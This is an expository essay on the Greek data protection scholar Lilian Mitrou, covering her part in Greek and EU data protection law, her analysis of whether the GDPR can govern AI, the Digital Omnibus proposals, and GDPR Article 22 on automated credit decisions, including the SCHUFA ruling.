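# Lilian Mitrou on data protection law and the regulation of AI

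## Lilian Mitrou's career and her part in making data protection law

Lilian Mitrou is a Greek lawyer and professor of data protection and information law at the University of the Aegean. Since the early 1990s she has worked on the rules that limit what governments and companies may do with information about people. More recently she has examined how well those rules fit artificial intelligence, notably in a 2019 study of AI and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She has also advised a prime minister, sat on the Greek data protection authority, helped to write many Greek statutes and led Greece's delegation while EU governments negotiated the GDPR. This experience gives her views weight, but they also call for some care, because she is often judging law that she helped to make or, in one case, a law that replaced her own committee's draft.

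### The law and its vocabulary

The GDPR has applied throughout the EU since 25 May 2018. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, whereas the 1995 directive it replaced only obliged each government to pass a national statute to the same effect. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Greece* notes that member states may still legislate differently in more than 50 areas. Lawyers call these permissions "opening clauses", and most of the Greek quarrel described below is about them.

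Personal data are any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, such as a name, a customer number or the location of a phone. That person is the data subject. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for the processing. When a bank scores a loan applicant, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller, even if it rents the scoring software. A controller needs a legal basis for processing, such as consent, a contract or a task in the public interest. It may not use the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, a rule called purpose limitation. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including data on health, genetics and religion. In every member state an independent supervisory authority hears complaints, investigates controllers and can fine them up to €20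 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR builds on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding with the Lisbon Treaty in 2009. The article gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. The data must be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legal basis. People may see the data collected about them and demand corrections, and an independent authority must check compliance with these rules.

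The idea of informational self-determination is older and comes from Germany. In 1983 West Germany planned a census under a law that let officials compare people's answers with local population registers and pass them on to other authorities. On 15 December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed the count but struck down the provisions permitting those uses. From the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality, the judges derived a person's right to decide, in principle, how others may obtain and use information about them. They were concerned with democracy as much as privacy, and argued that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may stay away from a meeting or a citizens' group for fear that someone will record their presence. They added that no piece of data is trivial any longer under automatic processing, because its importance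 depends on what a computer can combine it with. The state may override the right for a prevailing public interest, but only through a clear and proportionate statute.

### From Frankfurt to the Greek authority

Mitrou learned the subject in Germany, the country of that judgment. After studying law in Athens, she took a doctorate at the University of Frankfurt. Her supervisor was Spiros Simitis, according to *Lilian Mitrou*, a profile by ELIAMEP, the Athens think tank where she is now a senior policy adviser. Simitis was for many years the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the German state that passed the world's first data protection act in 1970. Her thesis compared how West Germany and France supervised data processing, according to her CV in the University of the Aegean's *Mitrou Lilian*. In 1993 Nomos, a German legal publisher, published her book on the institutional control of data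 protection. Her research focused more on who enforces the rules, and how independently, than on what the rules should be.

From 1996 to 2004 she advised Prime Minister Kostas Simitis, Spiros's brother, on the information society, public administration and independent authorities. In the same period she belonged to the Ministry of Justice committee that worked on Law 2472/1997, which implemented the 1995 directive in Greece. The title of her 1998 article in a German journal presents the Greek law as an example of trouble-free transposition. She sat on the Hellenic Data Protection Authority from 1999 to 2003 and represented Greece on the European Commission's committee on the protection of personal data from 1998 to 2004.

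She later served on drafting committees on electronic communications privacy, the storage of telecommunications data and the electronic monitoring of accused and convicted persons, according to the University of the Aegean. Between 1999 and 2004 she also assessed draft data protection and access-to-information laws from Central and Eastern Europe for the Council of Europe. She was a member of the National Council for Radio and Television, which supervises Greek broadcasters, from 2016 to 2023, according to ELIAMEP.

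She holds a chair at the Aegean, where she teaches in an engineering department. She is also a visiting professor at the Athens University of Economics and Business and the University of Piraeus, and editor-in-chief of the *Technology and Communication Law Journal*. She presides over a research and training institute as well. The European Public Law Organization's *The Institute for Privacy Law, Data Protection and Technology (IPL)* describes it as a meeting place for lawyers, engineers and sociologists.

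### Negotiating the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then had to agree on a text. Officials from each country did the Council's detailed work in a group called DAPIX, the Working Group on Information Exchange and Data Protection. Mitrou headed the Greek delegation there for both the GDPR and its companion, the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police and prosecutors.

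When Greece held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2014, she chaired DAPIX. The chair of such a group proposes compromise wording that enough delegations can accept. In June 2014 ministers reached a partial agreement on the regulation's reach over companies outside the EU and on transfers of data abroad. They settled the Council's position on the whole regulation a year later, and the final text dates from April 2016. A chair works for agreement more than for her own preferences, so the role does not mean that she wrote any particular article, but she knows at first hand which ambiguities in the text result from compromise.

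In March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply, Mitrou expressed reservations about it at an Athens event marking twenty years of the Greek data protection authority. In her slides, *Το νέο πλαίσιο προστασίας των προσωπικών δεδομένων* ("The new framework for the protection of personal data"), Mitrou (2018) called the regulation a signpost that records the EU's values and also its "contradictions", since the Union wants economic growth and support for technology along with autonomy and privacy. She left open whether the regulation's principles could adequately withstand technological and economic pressure.

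She emphasised that the new rules shifted responsibility to controllers. They would no longer have to notify the authority of their processing, but would have to assess the risks themselves, keep records and design safeguards into their systems. She feared that many would comply for show, motivated only by fines, and would treat the data protection officer, the in-house adviser whom many organisations must appoint, as a cure-all. She gave everyday examples of the practical difficulty, such as whether a duty to delete extends to the back-up copy. She closed by hoping that the next major reform would not again lead almost everyone to behave as if data protection were a brand-new obligation.

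### How Greece adapted its law

The GDPR needed no transposition, but Greece still had to decide how to use its opening clauses and had to transpose the Law Enforcement Directive. From June 2016 Mitrou chaired the committee that drafted the law for this. *GDPR Implementation* (2018), a survey of the member states as of 20 February that year, shows that the Greek government already had a draft, that a public consultation was running until early March, and that the bill was due to go to Parliament before Orthodox Easter on 8 April.

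Her slides from that March set out the committee's criteria. National rules were to exist only where, and as far as, the regulation permits them. Within those limits, the committee wanted to use Greece's discretion to strengthen people's rights without adding needless burdens for controllers. It wanted to write into the statute what the Greek authority, the Greek courts and the European courts in Luxembourg and Strasbourg had already decided. It also wanted clarity, above all in certain fields. The fields she named for special national rules included employment, research and freedom of information.

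In April 2018 Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, asked members of Parliament to amend Article 67 of the draft so that non-governmental organisations could act without a mandate from the people affected. The GDPR allows member states to grant this right, so the draft apparently gave data subjects less protection than it could have.

Parliament did not pass that draft. By February 2019 a new drafting committee was at work under another chairman, P. Filopoulos. Homo Digitalis addressed the same request to him in *Προτεινόμενη τροποποίηση στο σχέδιο Νόμου για την Προστασία Δεδομένων Προσωπικού Χαρακτήρα* (2019) ("Proposed amendment to the draft law on the protection of personal data"). Vagelis Papakonstantinou, a professor in Brussels, helped draft the eventual law, according to LSTS, a research group at his university. In July 2019 the Commission decided to take Greece to the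 EU Court of Justice for failing to transpose the Law Enforcement Directive. Law 4624/2019 came into force on 29 August, nearly 15 months after the GDPR began to apply, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted. It repealed most of Law 2472/1997, the act Mitrou had once held up as a model.

The new law has three parts, which Vlachopoulos and Christou, in *New GDPR law for Greece*, describe as rules on the supervisory authority, measures implementing the GDPR and the transposition of the directive. Some of the law's choices were modest and others more contentious. One of the modest ones was to let minors consent for themselves from age 15, which WSGR Data Advisor (2019), a law firm's blog, reported from the August draft.

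Mitrou spoke about the law at the Athens Bar Association within a month. In November 2019 she gave her assessment to Homo Digitalis, which had already complained about the law to the Commission. *Greece* (2019), an article for the European digital rights network EDRi, quoted her assessment at length. She praised one provision, Article 23, which bars insurers from processing genetic data for health and life insurance; in her view it removes the risk of discrimination based on a genetic diagnosis. She criticized the structure of the act, and thought its exceptions to purpose limitation were too wide and too vague. As an example, she cited the exception that lets private bodies process data to prevent threats to national or public security when a public body asks them to.

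She also objected to the restrictions on people's rights to information, access, correction and erasure. Article 23 of the GDPR permits such restrictions but requires legislators who use it to include safeguards, and she found that the Greek legislator had not fully done so. One clause lets a controller refuse to erase data on the ground that erasure would harm the data subject's own interests, which substitutes the controller's will for the person's. She concluded that Greece had used its discretion "not to enhance but to reduce the level of data protection". In early 2020 she published a seven-page report on the new framework in the *European Data Protection Law Review*.

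Greece's supervisory authority, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, reached much the same conclusion as Mitrou on the main points. Her verdict alone could be read as an author's disappointment, since the first committee had meant to use the same discretion in the opposite direction. In its *Γνωμοδότηση 1/2020* (2020) ("Opinion 1/2020"), dated 24 January, the Authority observed that the legislator had followed a German model, with separate rules for public and private bodies, and had departed from twenty years of Greek interpretation under the 1997 act. It found the split permissible in itself but objected to several of the articles.

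The Authority and the drafters clashed most clearly over Articles 24 to 26, on using data for a new purpose. The drafters had meant to create "national legal bases" for such use. The Authority replied that the GDPR lets a member state specify certain existing legal bases but not create new ones, and that the articles also lacked the required safeguards. It also objected on constitutional grounds to the provision on private bodies and security that had worried Mitrou, arguing that preventing security threats and prosecuting crime are core state powers, which the legislator cannot in principle hand to private parties. The Portuguese authority had already found a similar provision in Portuguese law contrary to the GDPR. The Greek tax administration, by contrast, complained that Articles 24 and 26 restricted it too much and would delay digital government.

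The choice of legal basis matters to ordinary people at work. Under Article 27, employers may process workers' data where the employment contract makes it necessary, and the drafters' explanatory report gave biometric data and location tracking as examples. The Authority considered that the proper basis for such monitoring is usually the employer's "legitimate interests". An employer relying on that basis has to show that its interests outweigh the worker's rights, and the worker can contest this. If the contract covers all the processing, there is little such balancing for the worker to contest.

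The drafters had a better case for Article 5, which gave public bodies a general permission to process data for public tasks. The GDPR requires such processing to have a basis in EU or national law, and the drafters believed that Greece had to supply one. The Authority read the requirement as meaning that national law must assign the task itself, clearly enough for people to foresee the processing. It therefore treated Article 5 as a redundant copy of the GDPR, improper under EU law but not in conflict with the regulation's substance. The Authority also wanted the ban on genetic data, which Mitrou had praised, to cover employment.

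The two assessments are not wholly independent. Konstantinos Lambrinoudakis, one of the opinion's three rapporteurs, belongs to Mitrou's institute and had edited a book with her in 2010. But Greek data protection is a small field, and Papakonstantinou, who worked on the law she criticized, belongs to the institute too. In any case, the objections rest on a comparison of two published texts, which anyone can repeat. They also had consequences, since the Authority announced that it would not apply any provision it found contrary to the GDPR or without support in an opening clause. A Greek company or ministry that relied only on the statute's wording could therefore be in breach, even though clarity was one of the first drafters' aims.

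### Digital government and AI

Mitrou's official work on AI is less well documented than her work on digital government. ELIAMEP says she has sat on or chaired committees preparing legislation in fields including artificial intelligence and digital governance, but it names neither the committees nor anything they produced. This is not enough to show that she contributed to any particular Greek AI law or strategy. The University of the Aegean records that she carried out drafting studies for the 2010 law on publishing the decisions of state bodies online, the electronic prescriptions law of the same year and the 2011 law on electronic government. Archimedes, a Greek unit for research in AI, data science and algorithms, hosts her profile, *Lilian Mitrou*.

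The Hellenic Data Protection Authority, of which Mitrou was once a member, has since acquired duties relating to artificial intelligence. Its *Legal Framework*, which lists the legislation it works under, now covers artificial intelligence, digital services and political advertising as well as data protection.

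## Whether the GDPR can govern AI

The GDPR has no provisions specific to artificial intelligence, although developers train many AI systems on personal data, and companies use those systems to judge people. In *Data Protection, Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Services*, Mitrou (2019) asked whether the regulation is nonetheless "artificial intelligence-proof" and answered with a qualified yes. The regulation applies to AI whenever personal data are involved, and although several of its principles fit machine learning badly, she thought it contained the tools to adapt.

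Microsoft commissioned the study in 2018. According to a note at the start, the opinions are the author's and do not necessarily reflect Microsoft's policy or position. The funding still matters because Microsoft sells the "cognitive services" of the title, ready-made tools that let developers add functions such as speech or face recognition to their own products. Mitrou also takes several examples from a Microsoft book, *The Future Computed*. A finding that existing law can deal with AI is convenient for a company that might otherwise face new law. Other parts of the analysis are less convenient, such as her point that a controller may have to give up AI where a less intrusive method would do. Mitrou dates the writing to December 2018, seven months after the GDPR began to apply, so she could draw on its text and regulators' guidance but on little enforcement.

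### How a law without AI rules covers AI

The EU's legislators made the GDPR technologically neutral by writing about the effects of processing on people rather than about particular techniques. Mitrou thinks this was deliberate and mostly wise. Mobile apps and internet-connected devices spread widely while the legislators were still negotiating, so a law that listed technologies would have been out of date from the start. The GDPR has no expiry date, but the Commission must report on it every four years and propose amendments where necessary. She concedes that neutrality has a drawback, since vague terms may be interpreted very differently over the years, creating legal uncertainty.

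Whether the GDPR applies to an AI system depends mostly on how the law defines personal data. A person is identifiable if they can be singled out, even if nobody knows their name. An advertising system singles someone out when it recognises the same phone each day and treats its owner differently from everyone else. The test covers all the means of identification that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the technology of the time. Mitrou cites advice from the EU's data protection authorities that a company planning to keep data for ten years should consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth. Predictions about a person can also be personal data. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, but a company that masks the names in a copy of its records and keeps the originals has not made the copy anonymous.

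"Processing" covers any operation on personal data, so the GDPR applies both when a developer trains a model on such data and when a bank uses the model to score an applicant. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Someone who uses an AI app for purely personal purposes is exempt, but the app's supplier is not.

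### The principles under strain

Once the GDPR applies, the controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent. Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a pre-ticked box does not count. But machine learning is valuable partly because it finds correlations that nobody was looking for, so a developer often cannot tell people in advance how their data will be used. Sensors and tracking software also gather much of the data by observation, which leaves no obvious moment to ask for consent. Few people read the notices they are given. Mitrou cites an estimate by the European Data Protection Supervisor that reading the terms of online services would take 25 days a year. She considers alternatives, such as the UK regulator's idea of asking in stages, for example when an app first requests a person's location, but still questions whether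 consent suits AI.

People may also withdraw their consent after the developer has trained a model on their data. Deleting a record from a database does not undo what the model has learned from it. Withdrawals can also skew the remaining data, which is worse for a start-up with a small dataset than for a large company. Mitrou mentions that developers could isolate or delete what the model learned from the withdrawn data, or retrain the model without it, but she does not examine whether either remedy is feasible.

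Because consent is so fragile, Mitrou expects organisations to turn to legitimate interests. The processing must be necessary for the controller's interest, and that interest must outweigh people's rights. She follows the UK regulator in reading "necessary" strictly, which excludes processing data that are only potentially interesting and processing that has a less intrusive alternative. A bank would have a reasonable case for training a fraud detector on card transactions, but probably not for adding its customers' social media posts in case they proved useful.

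Purpose limitation causes a different problem, because developers often want to train models on data that someone collected for another reason. Recital 50, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists what a controller must consider when it judges whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the controller collected the data, and what people could reasonably expect
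- the nature of the data
- the consequences of the new use for the people concerned
- the safeguards on both the old and the new processing

If the new purpose fails this test, the controller needs a new legal basis. Mitrou gives the example of a voice assistant, whose operator may not analyse recorded commands to extract biometric information. She reads the principle as barring arbitrary reuse, not all reuse, so much depends on judgement in each case. The regulation also makes an exception for scientific research, which it defines broadly enough to include privately funded work. Mitrou notes that the exception is hard to apply to AI, and cites the Norwegian authority's observation that when a model keeps learning from new data, there is no clear point where research ends and use begins.

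Mitrou calls data minimisation "almost by definition" opposed to machine learning systems that depend on collecting a great deal of data. Under the principle, controllers may hold only the data they need for their purpose, and may not store data in reserve. Yet in one survey she cites, 72% of businesses in the UK, France and Germany said they had gathered data they never used. Her solution draws on the Norwegian data protection authority, which recommends starting with a limited training set and watching how the model's accuracy changes as the developer adds more. Developers can then test how much data they need. This helps less where accuracy keeps improving with every addition, because the developer can always argue that it needs more.

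The accuracy principle requires data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. Mitrou argues that errors matter once a company uses the results to profile individuals, although some big data enthusiasts say they hardly matter in very large datasets. Correct data can also produce misleading predictions. For example, a model may rate a woman as less likely to be a chief executive because fewer women have had the chance to become one. A developer can check whether the training data are representative, but cannot check a prediction about a particular person before the outcome is known. The next section covers the study's discussion of fairness, transparency and automated decisions.

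### Impact assessments and data protection by design

Despite these conflicts, Mitrou does not call for the EU to rewrite the GDPR for AI. She argues that law always lags behind technology and that technology would change again while legislators consulted and negotiated, so constant revision would create a "vicious circle" and more legal uncertainty. She relies instead on two duties that oblige controllers to work out for themselves how the GDPR's general principles apply to a new technology. Both belong to the GDPR's risk-based approach, under which duties increase with the risk to people.

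Under the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when the planned processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The regulation does not define high risk, but three cases always count: systematic and extensive evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public areas. Mitrou thinks most AI applications will very likely need a DPIA.

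Suppose an employer wants software that ranks job applicants. Before using it, the employer must describe the processing and its purpose, and assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, for instance whether the software needs applicants' photographs. It must also assess the risks, which include discrimination as well as loss of privacy. A model trained on past hiring may score women lower because the firm used to hire few of them. The employer then chooses measures against those risks, such as removing some of the data or comparing the results for men and women. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for that officer's advice, and where appropriate it must seek the views of the people affected. The software's supplier has to help if it processes the data on the employer's behalf.

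If the employer cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the supervisory authority, which can give advice or use its corrective powers. The employer must also update the assessment when it adds features or purposes. Failure to carry out a required DPIA can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The other duty is data protection by design. A controller has to build safeguards into a system when deciding how to process the data, and maintain them while the system runs. These safeguards address the risks identified in the assessment. In Mitrou's view, this lets the legal framework adapt to new technology without new legislation.

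Mitrou acknowledges that an assessment can cover only known or foreseeable uses, and that people often understand a technology's consequences only long after it appears. This limit matters particularly for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list everything that customers will do with it. Her answer also depends heavily on how honestly controllers assess themselves, and she had already feared that many would comply only for show.

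Part of Mitrou's reply to that danger is ethics, which she sees as a way to support genuine compliance with the law rather than box-ticking, and not as a substitute for the law. Balancing interests and grading risks require someone to judge what is good or bad for people, and the GDPR has no formula for that judgement. An ethics code without legal duties behind it would leave the judgement to the company's goodwill.

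### The case for changing the law

Several scholars have argued that the problem is too fundamental for such tools to solve. Tal Zarsky, an Israeli law professor, called the GDPR "incompatible" with big data in the title of a 2017 article. He thought that companies would either ignore its rules on purpose limitation, data minimisation, sensitive data and automated decisions, or follow them and produce worse analysis, without necessarily giving people more privacy. Mitrou cites him on the special protection of sensitive data. If an algorithm can infer someone's health from their shopping, it becomes hard to distinguish health data from other data. A DPIA can reveal that processing conflicts with a GDPR principle, but it cannot make that processing lawful. Mitrou's answer therefore does not resolve Zarsky's objection on minimisation, where she herself sees something close to a contradiction.

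Nadezhda Purtova attacked the breadth of the definitions, which Mitrou regards as a strength. In *The law of everything* (2018), Purtova argued that where sensors are everywhere, any information can plausibly count as personal, even data on weather or waste water. A law with such demanding duties would then apply to nearly everything, and nobody could comply with it or enforce it properly. Mitrou accepts that AI challenges the concept of personal data and expects identifiability to change considerably, but she does not say where the limits of personal data should lie. The risk-based approach is a partial answer, because low-risk processing carries lighter duties, but the basic principles apply to all personal data whatever the risk.

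Matthew Humerick's objection, made in 2018, was that requiring developers to erase people's data from trained systems could cause "forced amnesia" in AI. He proposed letting developers keep what a system had learned before the erasure request, which would spare them costly retraining. But a person who withdrew consent could then not undo the use already made of their data, which would weaken the right to erasure just where Mitrou had found it hardest to apply.

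In *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law And Vice Versa*, Paal argued that the GDPR's main principles conflict directly with the way AI works and that the regulation is immensely burdensome for controllers. He therefore proposed that the EU consider a separate legal basis for AI processing. This would give developers more certainty than Mitrou's approach, under which each has to argue its own case. But the law would then have to define AI, and it would favour AI over other technologies that used the same data with the same effects.

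The European Parliamentary Research Service's study *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020), by the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor, came closer to Mitrou's view. Sartor found tensions between AI and the principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation, but thought that regulators and courts could interpret both in ways that allow useful AI. He saw no need for major changes to the GDPR, but wanted much more guidance from the authorities because the text doesn't explicitly answer many questions about AI and the uncertainty is itself a problem.

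### What the regulators made of the existing text

Some of that guidance came in December 2024, when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The Board answered that it depends on the model. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant chance that personal data could be extracted from it or obtained through ordinary queries, taking account of all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board was applying the identifiability test that Mitrou had described to AI models, which the GDPR's drafters hardly had in mind.

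The Board also accepted that legitimate interests can justify both developing and using a model if the controller passes the necessity and balancing tests. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order remedies as severe as erasing the dataset or even the model. EU law therefore does not guarantee what Humerick proposed.

The opinion supports Mitrou's claim that the GDPR can govern new AI systems. It also supports her warning about vagueness, since each authority must examine each model separately and two authorities could disagree. It does not test her main solution, because the Board expressly left DPIAs, data protection by design and the compatibility of purposes out of its analysis.

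### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several digital laws. A new Article 88c would have stated that controllers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

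The member states at first rejected much of the plan. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise in the Council removed the changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments also opposed Article 88c. At that point they were stricter than the European data protection authorities, which, according to Agence Europe, had favoured the article if legislators added safeguards.

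Six months later the governments reversed themselves. Their negotiating position of 21 October 2026 contains the AI provision under a new number, Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from a German site on AI, describes its main points:

| Subject | The Council's position |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Controllers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, without asking for consent |
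| Safeguards | Protective measures and the right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis |
| Sensitive data | Training data may contain them only incidentally; a company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Pseudonymised data | They are not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them |
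| Data breaches | Companies report to the authority only breaches likely to pose a high risk, within 96 hours instead of 72 |

Commentators disagree about how far Article 88bis changes the law. KIberblick points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interests, although whether the law allows this is contested, and that the balancing test would remain. In *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, its founder Max Schrems calls the text a "digital expropriation of Europeans" under which the profits of AI companies would typically prevail over privacy. noyb adds that the safeguards repeat duties that apply anyway.

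The new article refers to the existing legal basis, which is evidence against the claim that it would automatically make everything done with AI lawful. But noyb has a point that the change favours developers. The Board had already accepted legitimate interests as a basis for AI where the tests are met, so courts may well ask what the new article adds. They could reasonably conclude that it creates a presumption in the developer's favour, which would weaken the strict test of necessity that Mitrou set out in 2019.

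The proposal also departs from technological neutrality, because a company could claim the benefit of the new article by describing a project as AI. This moves partway towards Paal's separate legal basis. The rule on pseudonymised data partly answers Purtova's complaint, but it would weaken protection if recipients later found ways to identify people. The Commission's decision to propose amendments suggests that case-by-case interpretation had not given developers the certainty they wanted. But the governments changed their minds within six months, which illustrates Mitrou's argument that legislating for a particular technology is slow and unstable.

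None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Germany's reported objections concerned matters such as cookie rules and the lack of a prior impact study. Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* ("EU states decide on cookie banners, AI training and more"), reports that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement in early October.

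## Automated decisions, profiling and the right to an explanation

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The bank's software compares her income, debts and payment history with those of past borrowers, gives her a score and refuses her. Scoring her is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as reliability, health or behaviour. Mitrou points out that the GDPR does not regulate profiling separately, so the ordinary legal bases and principles apply to it. Article 22 adds stricter rules when automated processing leads to a decision that seriously affects someone.

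### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people a right not to have software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In Mitrou's reading, a decision falls outside the article only if a human has independently assessed the underlying data and has the authority to re-examine the model's recommendation. A loan officer who merely clicks "confirm" would not meet this test. Mitrou takes it from the Norwegian data protection authority, which adds that companies cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. But she cites scholars who doubt that anyone can meaningfully review a process built on other companies' data and opaque models.

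A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties, for example by denying them unemployment benefit or entry to a country. The GDPR does not define a similarly significant effect, but Recital 71 in its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The loan refusal is therefore covered. The bank may still automate it in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant
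- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards
- the applicant has explicitly consented

The contract exception seems to suit a bank, but it is debatable whether automation is "necessary" when an employee could read the application. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would settle this by allowing automation under the exception even where a human could have decided.

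Mitrou has the most doubts about explicit consent. She asks how anyone can give informed consent to a process that may be inherently opaque, and how a company could explain it clearly. Someone applying to a bank, for example, can understand that a computer will decide, but perhaps not which facts will count against them. They also have little real choice if the bank offers no other way to apply.

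A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as the applicant's medical history. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, the bank may base an automated decision on this data only if she explicitly consents to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the bank must also protect her rights.

When a company relies on contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Mitrou sees these safeguards as a counterbalance to the exceptions that allow such decisions. A refused applicant could ask an employee to look again, explain that a missed payment resulted from a bank error, and demand a new decision. This helps only if the employee is free to override the software's decision. Mitrou cites a warning in a Council of Europe report that junior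 staff may find it hard to depart from a result that appears mathematically objective.

### Whether a credit score is a decision

In 2019 Mitrou called the Article 22 right "quite narrow" and wrote that it leaves out activities that prepare a decision. Many banks buy their scores from credit agencies, so an agency could say that it only prepares the decision, while the bank could say that its own staff make it.

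The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

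The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They read the word "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Treating the score as only preparation would also leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not demand the special information on automated decisions from the agency, because the agency would have made no decision, and the bank generally would not have it.

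The ruling supersedes Mitrou's general statement about preparatory steps, at least for scores that largely determine the outcome. It does not clearly supersede her example, the creation of the original profile criteria. An agency that decides its model should count missed payments has not yet evaluated any particular applicant. Article 22 also remains somewhat narrow, because the judges did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the article to cover it. A bank that often departs from the score after a genuine review could still argue that the agency's calculation falls outside Article 22.

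The CJEU also read the article as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. The prohibition applies even if the applicant never invokes it, so SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The German court had identified only one candidate, a provision of national law, and the CJEU left it to that court to decide whether the provision qualified.

### Fairness and the meaning of a score

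A lawful decision can still rest on a misunderstood score. Mitrou borrows an example from Microsoft's book *The Future Computed*, in which a bank's system gives some applicants a "70 percent risk of default". Of 100 such applicants, about 70 would default and 30 would repay. Loan officers who read the score as simply "bad credit risk" would refuse all 100, which is unfair to the 30 who would repay.

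However, refusing the whole group may make commercial sense for the bank, because the score cannot identify the 30 who would repay. If the bank earned €100 on each repaid loan and lost €500 on each default, lending to all 100 would cost it €32,000. The example is more persuasive as an argument for human review, because an applicant can give a reviewer facts the model did not have, such as a new permanent job.

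Mitrou understands fairness mainly as a duty of controllers that goes beyond transparency. Controllers must know how their systems affect individuals and groups, and bias can enter those systems at several stages. A bank that rarely lent to members of a minority will have few records about them, so its model may judge them less reliably. Designers may choose factors that disadvantage a group, or people may label the training data according to their own prejudices. Mitrou also warns that users may trust the result more than a colleague's judgment because they assume that technical systems are more precise than people.

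Better data will not remove every form of bias. Mitrou mentions "statistical discrimination", which can occur when risks really do differ between groups. If one group defaults more often because its members earn less, even an accurate model may give a reliable member of that group a worse score. She also cites COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, as a case of discrimination against black defendants. Using COMPAS as her example, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why this is hard to fix. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot indicate the same risk in both groups and also have the same error rates for both. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and Mitrou does not say which the GDPR requires.

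Mitrou bases the controller's duty to prevent discriminatory effects on Recital 71, which also calls for appropriate statistical procedures. Recitals help to interpret a law but are not binding on their own. The CJEU has since given Recital 71 more force by holding in SCHUFA that a national law authorising automated decisions must include both duties among its safeguards.

### What the bank must tell the applicant

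Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller, such as a bank assessing a loan applicant, to tell her that it uses automated decision-making and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for her. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant, and Article 14 when it gets them elsewhere, for example from a credit agency.

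Mitrou argues that information is "meaningful" if the person concerned can understand it. A plain description is more useful than computer code. A bank might say that it compares income with existing debts, checks for missed payments in the past three years, and refuses applicants below a certain score.

Mitrou recognises several limits on explaining automated decisions. A company may have trade secrets or intellectual property to protect, though she cites the Norwegian data protection authority, which thinks a company can usually tell people what they need to protect their interests without revealing its secrets. A tax office that published the signs it uses to detect fraud would help cheats avoid them. Some models change continually or involve randomness, which makes a result hard to reproduce, and even the designers may not understand how a neural network reached its answer. Mitrou cites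 one author who thinks explaining such a network may be impossible, and another who disagrees because researchers are making progress on interpretable AI. She thinks none of these limits removes the growing demand to know where and how algorithms judge people.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

The applicant cannot learn why the bank refused her from general information about the scoring system. Under Recital 71, she should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not list an explanation among the safeguards. Mitrou nevertheless accepts a right to one. She regards it as a more specific form of the right to information, and derives it from transparency after the event and from the accountability of those who use algorithms.

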